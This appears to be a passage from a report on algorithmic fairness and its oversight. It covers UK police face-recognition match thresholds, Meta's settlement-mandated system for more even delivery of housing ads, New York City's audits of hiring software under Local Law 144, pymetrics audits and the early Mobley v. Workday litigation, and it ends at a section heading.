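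British forces buy face-recognition software from several companies, including NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. A force can therefore easily take a threshold from a test of another company's software, as Essex Police seems to have done. It used Corsight AI's software for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the force planned a threshold of "0.6 or above" to equalise false positive rates between groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, which other forces used. That test could not show whether 0.6 was fair on Corsight's scale.

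Essex Police's list of deployments ends on August 26, 2025. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, but does not say whether the borrowed threshold was one of them. In March 2026 the force released the results of a laboratory test of Corsight's own software. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software found 89% of the people on a watchlist, and the laboratory saw no statistically significant differences by sex or ethnicity.

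Cambridge researchers had also tested the Essex system, using paid actors. At the same threshold of 55, it recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, and it was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. A threshold that works well on a laboratory's photographs may therefore work much worse, and less evenly, in the field.

Searching a larger database also produces more false positives. Biometric Update reports that when the laboratory lengthened the Corsight watchlist from 1,800 to 18,000 images, false positives rose from about one in 57,000 searches to one in 5,700. The Police National Database holds about 100 times as many images as the laboratory's database in the Cognitec test. If false positives rose in proportion to database size, the 0.04% rate for white people would become about 4%, and the rates for Asian and Black people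 would be far higher. This is a rough estimate because the real database has a different mix of people, but the laboratory's figures probably understate how often police searches return a wrong face at a given threshold.

### An old version and the question of blame

The laboratory tested version 5.5, which Cognitec released in 2020. By the time the results came out, the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec's marketing manager, Elke Oberg, told the publication that several upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. If so, the company can argue that it had already dealt with the fault and that the police kept using the faulty version.

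Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology give this some independent support. Cognitec's false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between algorithms from 2018 and 2024. But those tests covered other Cognitec algorithms, and the British laboratory did not test version 5.9. The US results make it likely that an upgrade would have helped, but they do not show how much of the gap would have remained.

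The Home Office's own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey. It could have asked for a newer version then. Cognitec also bears some blame, since it released version 5.5 when the industry already knew about such bias. How to divide the blame depends partly on whether the contract required Cognitec to offer upgrades, and on who had to pay for and install them. Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators might insist on contracts that limit how long a customer can use a product.

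An upgrade would also have required a new threshold and new tests, because a new algorithm can change the scale of the scores. Keeping the old version avoids that work but also keeps the old errors. As public authorities, the Home Office and police have a legal duty to give due regard to equality whichever version they run, and they cannot pass that duty to their supplier.

### The replacement, the inspection and the planned watchdog

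In December 2025, the Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement algorithm but did not name the supplier. It said that police could use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old software had such a setting, at least for false positives, but the police gave up their higher threshold after a month. The replacement will solve the problem only if its fair setting returns enough correct matches for forces to keep using that setting. The Home Office first expected to introduce the algorithm in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, says forces can start using it next year and calls it "without bias".

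The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to examine these searches. In early 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" them, Biometric Update reported in *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The inspectorate's findings of November 2026 were more critical, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, up from 56% before the threshold change. The increase does not show that the searches had improved, because a lower threshold would also raise the share.

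The inspectors found that some officers relied on possible matches without enough other checks, which undermines the main defence of the lower threshold. They also found that police did not always record their use of the software. Without those records, an investigator may be unable to trace a wrongful arrest to a false match, so the absence of reported cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

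Police can currently lower a match threshold without a judge's approval, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The government's plans of November 4 would limit them further. The Home Office promises independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a legal code of practice that ministers would write in consultation with a new watchdog. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the watchdog would also take over the work of existing oversight bodies.

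Ministers would thus control the general rules, and the watchdog would enforce them. The announcement does not say who would set thresholds, who would commission the tests or whether the results would have to be public. Unless the code says otherwise, the NPCC could keep choosing the national threshold and the Home Office could keep commissioning the tests. William Webster, the current commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but found them short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who will judge whether a particular technology is effective and acceptable, and how national standards will emerge. He hopes to find the answers in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on November 17.

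A duty to test would not by itself have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the police already had the laboratory's findings beforehand. The code could instead cap the false positive rate for every group, measured on the software and database that police use. Forces could then lower the threshold only as far as the cap allowed, and if they went further, the watchdog would have a clear breach to take to court.

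## Meta's court-supervised adjustment of who sees housing ads

British police chiefs raised their match threshold without any outside order and reversed the change after a month. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had less freedom because it settled a federal lawsuit in 2022 by agreeing to change how it distributes housing ads, meet numerical targets for sex and race, and let an outside reviewer check the results.

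### Skew that advertisers did not ask for

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as all adults within 15 miles of a city, and Meta decides who in that audience sees the ad. In 2019, after civil rights groups sued, Meta stopped housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, sex or ZIP code. Around that time, researchers began to find that Meta's delivery system could steer ads toward certain groups even when advertisers chose very broad audiences.

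The skew can arise in the auction that Meta runs each time it has space to show somebody an ad. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a technical paper, explains that the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of $10 per click and a quality score worth $0.05, and the best rival ad has a total value of $0.28. If Meta predicts a 3% chance that a man will click, the landlord's ad is worth $0.35 and wins. If it predicts a 2% chance for a woman, the ad is worth $0.25 and loses. When predictions differ in this way across many users, more men than women see the ad, although the landlord wanted to reach both.

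The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on June 21, 2022. According to its case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the Act protects. It also claimed disparate impact, because the algorithms affected users differently depending on their group. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the two sides settled the same day, so no court ruled on either claim. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and gave up a tool that helped housing advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers. It also agreed to build a new delivery system for housing ads, the Variance Reduction System.

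### One ad, step by step

The system starts from the eligible audience, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta defines as everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw. Suppose 60,000 women and 40,000 men are eligible to see the landlord's ad, and the women saw an average of 300 ads each and the men 450. Each sex then accounts for 18 million impressions (showings of an ad), so the baseline is half women and half men.

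Meta next looks at the actual audience, the people who have seen this particular ad, and works out each group's share of its impressions. The figures after the first 1,000 impressions might look like this:

| Group | Baseline | Landlord's ad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 38% | −12 |
| Men | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| Black | 20% | 12% | −8 |
| Hispanic | 25% | 22% | −3 |
| White | 45% | 55% | +10 |
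| Other | 10% | 11% | +1 |

The settlement calls the gap between the two distributions the variance, though it is not the variance of ordinary statistics. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

variance = ½ Σ |baseline share − delivered share|.

To match the baseline, Meta would have to move 12% of the impressions for the landlord's ad between sexes and 11% between racial groups.

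A controller then tries to shrink both figures. Meta trained it by trial and error in simulations, rewarding it when the variance fell, regardless of what had caused it. In each auction, the controller receives the latest group totals, information about the ad and a numerical summary of the user's past activity, but not the user's sex or race. It then raises the landlord's bid or leaves it unchanged. If it multiplies the bid by 1.2 for the woman in the example above, the ad's value rises from $0.25 to $0.29, and she sees the ad.

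Meta measures again after a fixed number of impressions, and the controller adjusts its strategy. If the next 3,000 impressions include 1,560 to women, women will have received 1,940 of 4,000, or 48.5%, and the variance by sex will have fallen to 1.5%. The system has more chances to correct the delivery of a widely shown ad. Meta gives the example of a measurement every 15 impressions, which allows 1,000 rounds for an ad with 15,000 impressions but only ten for an ad with 150. The goals for sex and race can also conflict, since showing the ad to another white woman would narrow the gap by sex but widen the gap by race.

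### Estimated race and deliberate noise

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but does not record their race. It uses BISG to estimate race from surname and address, and assigns a user to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. The person in the earlier example with a 63% chance of being Black would count as Black.

Meta also adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy. This stops anyone from comparing totals to work out one user's estimated race, the way the modeller could with the lender's bias estimator.

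The noise makes the measurements less reliable. For *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the outside reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, created artificial users and ads and had Meta process them 30 times. The average variance by race was 6.7% with noise and 5.0% without. The share of ads with a variance of 5% or less was 32.9% with noise and 54.2% without. On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse than they were, which counts against the suspicion that Meta used it to hide a gap. But the measured variance of a single ad can be badly wrong. One ad's ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its impressions never changed.

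### The targets and the results

The settlement did not set the targets, and it would have lapsed at the end of 2022 if the two sides had failed to agree on them. They agreed on what share of housing ads must have a variance of no more than 10%, and what share must have no more than 5%. The U.S. Department of Justice had Meta meet these targets in stages. The table includes ads with at least 300 impressions. It compares the first reporting period, January to April 2023, with May to August 2024, which Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers.

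| Share of ads with a variance of | Target, 2023 | Result, 2023 | Target, 2024 | Result, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| 5% or less by sex | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| 10% or less by estimated race | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 5% or less by estimated race | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met separate, somewhat higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and Guidehouse verified its compliance in the periods between these two. In the 2024 period, about one ad in six still had a variance by race above 10%, and the targets did not limit how skewed those ads could be.

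### What the reviewer could see and the court could order

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the government consented, and Meta paid the fees. If the two sides had disagreed, the court could have chosen somebody else. Neither side could propose a firm that had already worked for either of them on the case.

For each housing ad, Guidehouse received totals from Meta: the baseline and actual impressions for each group, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the results and they matched Meta's. Because Meta supplied the totals, the match confirmed the arithmetic but not the totals. The tests on artificial data also let Guidehouse check how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added up impressions. But *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Guidehouse ran no ads of its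 own and received no information on costs.

The settlement entitled Guidehouse to any information it needed to verify the targets, and a dispute over access could go to court. Guidehouse had a narrow view of the system mainly because its task was limited to that verification. Nobody had asked it to assess whether the targets were the right ones or whether the system helped people find homes.

If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and propose a remedy. If it missed targets in two consecutive periods, the government could start a formal dispute and, if talks failed, ask the court to impose "any remedy authorized by law or equity". Only Meta and the government could use this procedure, not users who never saw a housing ad. Unlike in Upstart's voluntary monitorship, Meta had to make the change, an outsider verified it, and a court could enforce it.

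### What happened when outsiders tested the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system with the tools available to an ordinary advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Running housing ads without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised other things, including golf, a hair product and two universities. They drew their audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race, and arranged them so that a viewer's location revealed their race. Each ad ran for a day with a budget of $20.

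In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system. Part of the improvement by race comes from how the researchers measured it. Outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which were bound to be fairly close to their own average. Even so, the experiment shows that the system changes who sees an ad and makes delivery more uniform.

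The system also makes ads more expensive. Across all 36 pairs, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad in four of six comparisons. Critics call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without anybody gaining. Advertisers pay the extra cost without learning about it, because Meta doesn't report the boosts or their cost.

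When the researchers split the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they reached more people in every group for the same money. This shows that the added cost comes from Meta's design and that fairness does not require it. But a company that set budgets openly by race would invite the claim of disparate treatment that Meta's system was built to avoid.

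Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). The researchers ran the hair product ad under each label. With the housing label, about 43% to 44% of its viewers were Black. With the job and credit labels, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. One ad shown to three audiences is weak evidence, but it suggests that the system changed who saw the ad much less where no court could enforce a target.

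### Objections to the design, and Meta's answers

The system matches delivery to the eligible audience but does not change who is eligible. If a landlord advertises around a mostly white suburb and 85% of the eligible audience is white, an ad that delivers 85% of its impressions to white users has a variance of zero. Meta answers that the eligible audience is a reasonable baseline because housing advertisers must choose a radius of at least 15 miles and cannot target by sex, age or ZIP code, and that the government agreed to it. Those limits prevent the crudest exclusions, but an area 15 miles in radius can still reflect residential segregation. The weighting also distorts the baseline. In the landlord's case, women were 60% of the eligible people but only half of the baseline, because they had seen fewer ads.

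Impression counts are also a poor measure of how many people learn of a home. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, gives the example of an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, which would count as perfectly balanced. Imana and colleagues add that under a target based on the share of ads, an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions, so Meta could in theory have met its target for race while exempting most impressions. Nothing indicates that it did, and in Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the thresholds slightly more often than the wider group.

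The lawsuit also concerned religion, disability, national origin and family status, but the system covers only sex and race, and measures them separately. If the baseline audience is half women and half Black, an ad shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, has no variance on either measure but reaches no Black women. Meta says there is no established way to measure other characteristics and that they raise greater privacy problems.

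Meta says privacy and civil rights experts advised it not to collect or infer individuals' race, so it had only estimated totals for each racial group. That protects users, but errors in BISG can hide a gap between groups, as in the earlier lending example. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off but accepted that cut-off because it is standard practice.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) raises the legal difficulty that, if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if Meta had used sex and race directly. Meta concedes that its summaries of users probably correlate somewhat with both, but stresses that the summaries also depend on many other things, such as the time of day and current events. The fairness adjuster described earlier faces the same difficulty when it relies on people's addresses.

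Outsiders can repeat the paired-ad test but not Guidehouse's calculation, because Meta does not publish the totals for each ad. Ebadolahi concludes that nobody can fully audit the system independently. Meta designed its safeguards so that even analysts reviewing the system's output could not identify a user's race or sex. Protecting that information is a good reason to withhold individual records, a weaker reason to withhold group totals that already have noise added, and no reason to withhold what the system costs advertisers.

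### After June 2026

The settlement took effect when the court approved it on June 27, 2022, and its four-year term ended on June 27, 2026. The court would have had to approve ending it early, and both sides would have had to agree to extend it. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an early end or an extension, so the agreement most likely expired on schedule.

Public reporting seems to have stopped much earlier. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. Austin had written in December 2023 that Meta would post reports on an ongoing basis. The public therefore has no results for the agreement's last 22 months. This gap does not mean that Meta missed its targets, because the settlement required a report every four months but did not require anyone to publish it.

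It is unclear whether the system still operates. As of July 2026, Meta's announcement of the system had no notice that the system had ended. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, the company's rules for advertisers as of May 2026, keep the limits on targeting but do not mention the system. If the settlement has expired, Meta can weaken the system or switch it off without telling the court or a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government's promise not to sue lasted only as long as the settlement. But a new federal case based on disparate impact looks unlikely while the housing department is trying to repeal its own regulation on such claims. Outsiders could check whether the system is still running by repeating the paired-ad test. If the housing label no longer changes who sees an ad, Meta has probably turned the system off.

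## New York City's required audits of hiring software

New York City requires employers that use software to screen job applicants to have an outsider test it every year for unequal results by race and sex, and to publish the results. The law sets no limit on how unequal those results may be, whereas Meta had to meet numerical targets for its housing ads. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. No other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial systems before, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

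### Which tools count and who must act

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates for a job or promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has been audited within the past year. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgment.

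The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed this definition. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer would therefore need an audit of a tool if it gave the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, but not if it gave the score 40% and the interview 60%. According to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, several companies set their audits aside after the department published this definition.

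The employer is responsible for the audit, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the vendor that built the tool is not. *Null Compliance* explains that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software developers based elsewhere. A vendor may still commission an audit and share it with its customers, and the law lets the two sides decide who pays.

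The auditor must not have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, it may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either, though evidently it may charge a fee. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and the ratios between those rates. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A first violation can cost an employer as much as $500, later ones cost $500 to $1,500 apiece, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate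 violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### What the auditor calculates

The city's impact ratio is the adverse impact ratio (AIR) that lenders use, except that the comparison group is always the one with the highest selection rate. The auditor must calculate it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and every combination of the two. The invented figures below show why the combinations matter.

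| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.91 |
| White | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.91 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.83 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |

Women and Black applicants both have a ratio of 0.91, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, but Black women have a ratio of 0.67. Meta's system, which measured sex and race separately, could not have detected this gap. New York's audit would detect it unless the group is very small. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the employer must still publish that group's numbers. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted a fifth of all ratios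 for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a gap among higher scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

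The audit does not cover age or disability. Auditors also may not estimate anyone's race from names and addresses, which fair-lending analysts do using a method called BISG. This keeps BISG's errors out of the results, but it also excludes everyone who did not state their race. The employer must publish how many people were excluded for this reason.

### No passing score

The department's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of Hispanic men score above the median, but a quarter of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The department states that the law does not require any specific action after an audit, though employers must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination.

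The law relies on publicity instead. In theory, applicants can avoid employers with bad results, and employers will press vendors for fairer tools. This works only if applicants find and understand the audits.

### Audits that use other employers' data

An audit should normally use records of how the tool treated real applicants. A small employer may have too few records for a meaningful result, so the rules let a vendor pool records from several customers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The employers in the pool may have been hiring for different kinds of jobs.

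Suppose our bank uses a screening tool to hire tellers and contributes its records to a pool with other employers.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| All together | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

The bank can post the pooled ratio of 0.96, even though its own ratio is 0.60. Pooling can also create a gap that no employer has. If one company selects 60% of its white applicants and 60% of its Black applicants, and another selects 30% of each, neither company has a gap. But if 80 of 100 white applicants and only 20 of 100 Black applicants apply to the first company, and the rest apply to the second, the pooled ratio is 0.67.

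Employers without enough records may instead use test data, such as invented applications. The department has not set requirements for test data or defined how many records are enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that creating test data requires at least black-box access to the tool, which an auditor hired by the employer may have to get from the vendor.

### How few employers published an audit

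*Null Compliance* reports the results of a search for audits by 155 Cornell University students in autumn 2023. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

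On average, the students clicked through 19 pages looking for an audit. None of the audits explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tool because a person had enough influence over the result. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell an employer that ignored the law from one the law does not cover. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about warehouses or shops.

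Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for a companion study in 2024 said that, in their experience, many tools, perhaps most, had ratios below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups, and the researchers could not establish why.

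Employers have a reason to publish selectively, because a low ratio on a public website can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fines. This incentive and the interviews both suggest that the published ratios are better than the typical tool's, though nobody can say by how much without seeing the missing audits.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors typically have no direct access to a vendor's training data or to how its model works. Citing the interviews, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor among auditors' common obstacles. The city's audit can still go ahead because it needs only the outcomes and each applicant's group. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in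 AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, of the audit firm Eticas.ai, describe software they built to automate the audit. An auditor who sees only outcomes can measure a gap between groups but is unlikely to find its cause or notice that the vendor left out some records.

### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits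 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published an audit, so the review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

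The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than follow up complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised better training and records and help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to investigate fully the violations the Comptroller had found, or to look for violations without a complaint. An employer that posts nothing therefore still runs little risk, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they never learn about.

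Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

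### An audit that the vendor invited

Before the city's law existed, one vendor, pymetrics, let outsiders examine its software much more closely. The company has applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random people in its database. It then adjusts the model so that no group falls below the four-fifths threshold, and the employer receives only the adjusted model.

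For *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Christo Wilson and other academics at Northeastern University examined the company's source code to check that it worked this way. They inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

Critics objected that pymetrics had paid for the audit, and some of its employees were co-authors of the paper. The academics could publish whatever they found, and their fee did not depend on the result. These terms reduce the pressure to approve a client's product, but the audit covered only whether the code did what the company claimed. The academics did not check whether the games pick good employees or how the models treated applicants once employers began using them.

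### Gaps that appear job by job

Bommasani and colleagues, at Stanford and two other universities, studied those applicants using records the company gave them of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could not edit or veto their work. Its models recommended 58% of applications on average. A typical position drew more than 2,000 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look at those the models did not recommend.

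Across all positions combined, the results pass the four-fifths test. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest ratio, between Black and white applicants, is 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where a ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance, after allowing for the number of positions tested.

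| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to white applicants, all positions together | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most successful group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to positions where the model had adverse impact on them. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of these gaps. Under US guidelines, discrimination is judged job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should judge it that way too. They criticise New York's guidance because it appears to call for merging all the data.

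The study does not test the city's audits directly, because the records end before enforcement began. An audit of one pymetrics model would also cover less than the company-wide total does, although a single model could serve several positions. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and many lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does not apply. The researchers also could not tell whether a fairer model would have served each employer equally well. Even with these limits, the pooled ratio is not a good guide to a particular job.

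The findings are consistent with the 2021 audit but limit what can be concluded from it. A model can satisfy the four-fifths rule on a vendor's test group and fail it on the people who apply for a given job, much as Putzel and Lee's corrections failed on new people, so a vendor that adjusts its models before release still has to check them afterwards.

When employers share a vendor, individual applicants are also affected. Among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics' models rejected 10% for all four. If the rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 42%, roughly 3% would have been rejected for all four. The company reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor session can count against that person at several employers. New York's audits cannot detect these repeated rejections, because they compare groups and do not follow a person from one employer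 to the next.

### What an employer or vendor may change

Employers that find a gap between groups have less freedom to correct scores than lenders do. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (section 703(l)). Congress added the ban in 1991, largely to end "race-norming", in which public employment offices ranked applicants only against others of their own race. The offices could report two applicants of different races with the same raw score to an employer as being at, say, the 75th and 55th percentiles.

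The ban rules out the separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed. An added correction like Eberhard's, which can be fitted using data on race and then applied without it, is as hard to classify under this ban as under credit law.

Employers and vendors are in a stronger legal position if they address disparities before anyone takes the test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven could not throw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern without strong evidence that using them would have made the city liable for disparate impact. The Court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everybody. A vendor that compares several models and releases the one with the smallest gap between groups can rely on this reasoning, because it then scores every applicant by the same formula.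 The law is less settled on whether a vendor may also use race in training the model, as a fairness constraint does.

For future applicants, the employer can choose another tool or lower the cut-off for everyone. If a cut-off passes 60% of white women and 40% of Black women, a lower one might pass 80% and 68%, which would raise the ratio between the two rates from 0.67 to 0.85 but require many more interviews. The employer could also give the score less weight, which might take the tool outside Local Law 144 and end the audits. The employer usually cannot retrain the model. At pymetrics, a client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees it was trained on.

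Leaving the gap alone is also risky, because Title VII prohibits practices with an unjustified disparate impact. The Trump administration opposes such claims, but they are written into the statute, so it cannot remove them by changing a regulation, as the CFPB did for credit. Rejected applicants can still sue. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces Title VII, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the old legal question of whether a screening tool measures what the job requires still applies to the new software. An employer may struggle to answer that question about a model whose inner workings it has never seen, and *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether the vendor can also be held liable.

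## Mobley v. Workday: dividing responsibility between software vendor and employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in federal court in California. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far cover only which claims can go ahead, who can join them and what evidence each side must hand over.

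### The claims and the tools

Three more named plaintiffs have joined Mobley. They claim that Workday's screening has a disparate impact by race, age, disability and sex. Workday denies this. It told Reuters that its tools use only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). But qualifications can reveal age and race. Mobley's résumé, for example, shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution.

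The dispute centres on three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and gives the employer a label, such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants for new openings. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Mobley also alleges that Workday's platform uses personality tests and pymetrics' software, and that people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on such tests. Workday's lawyers replied that this part of the platform only connects employers to other companies' AI, but they offered no evidence.

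### The vendor as the employers' agent

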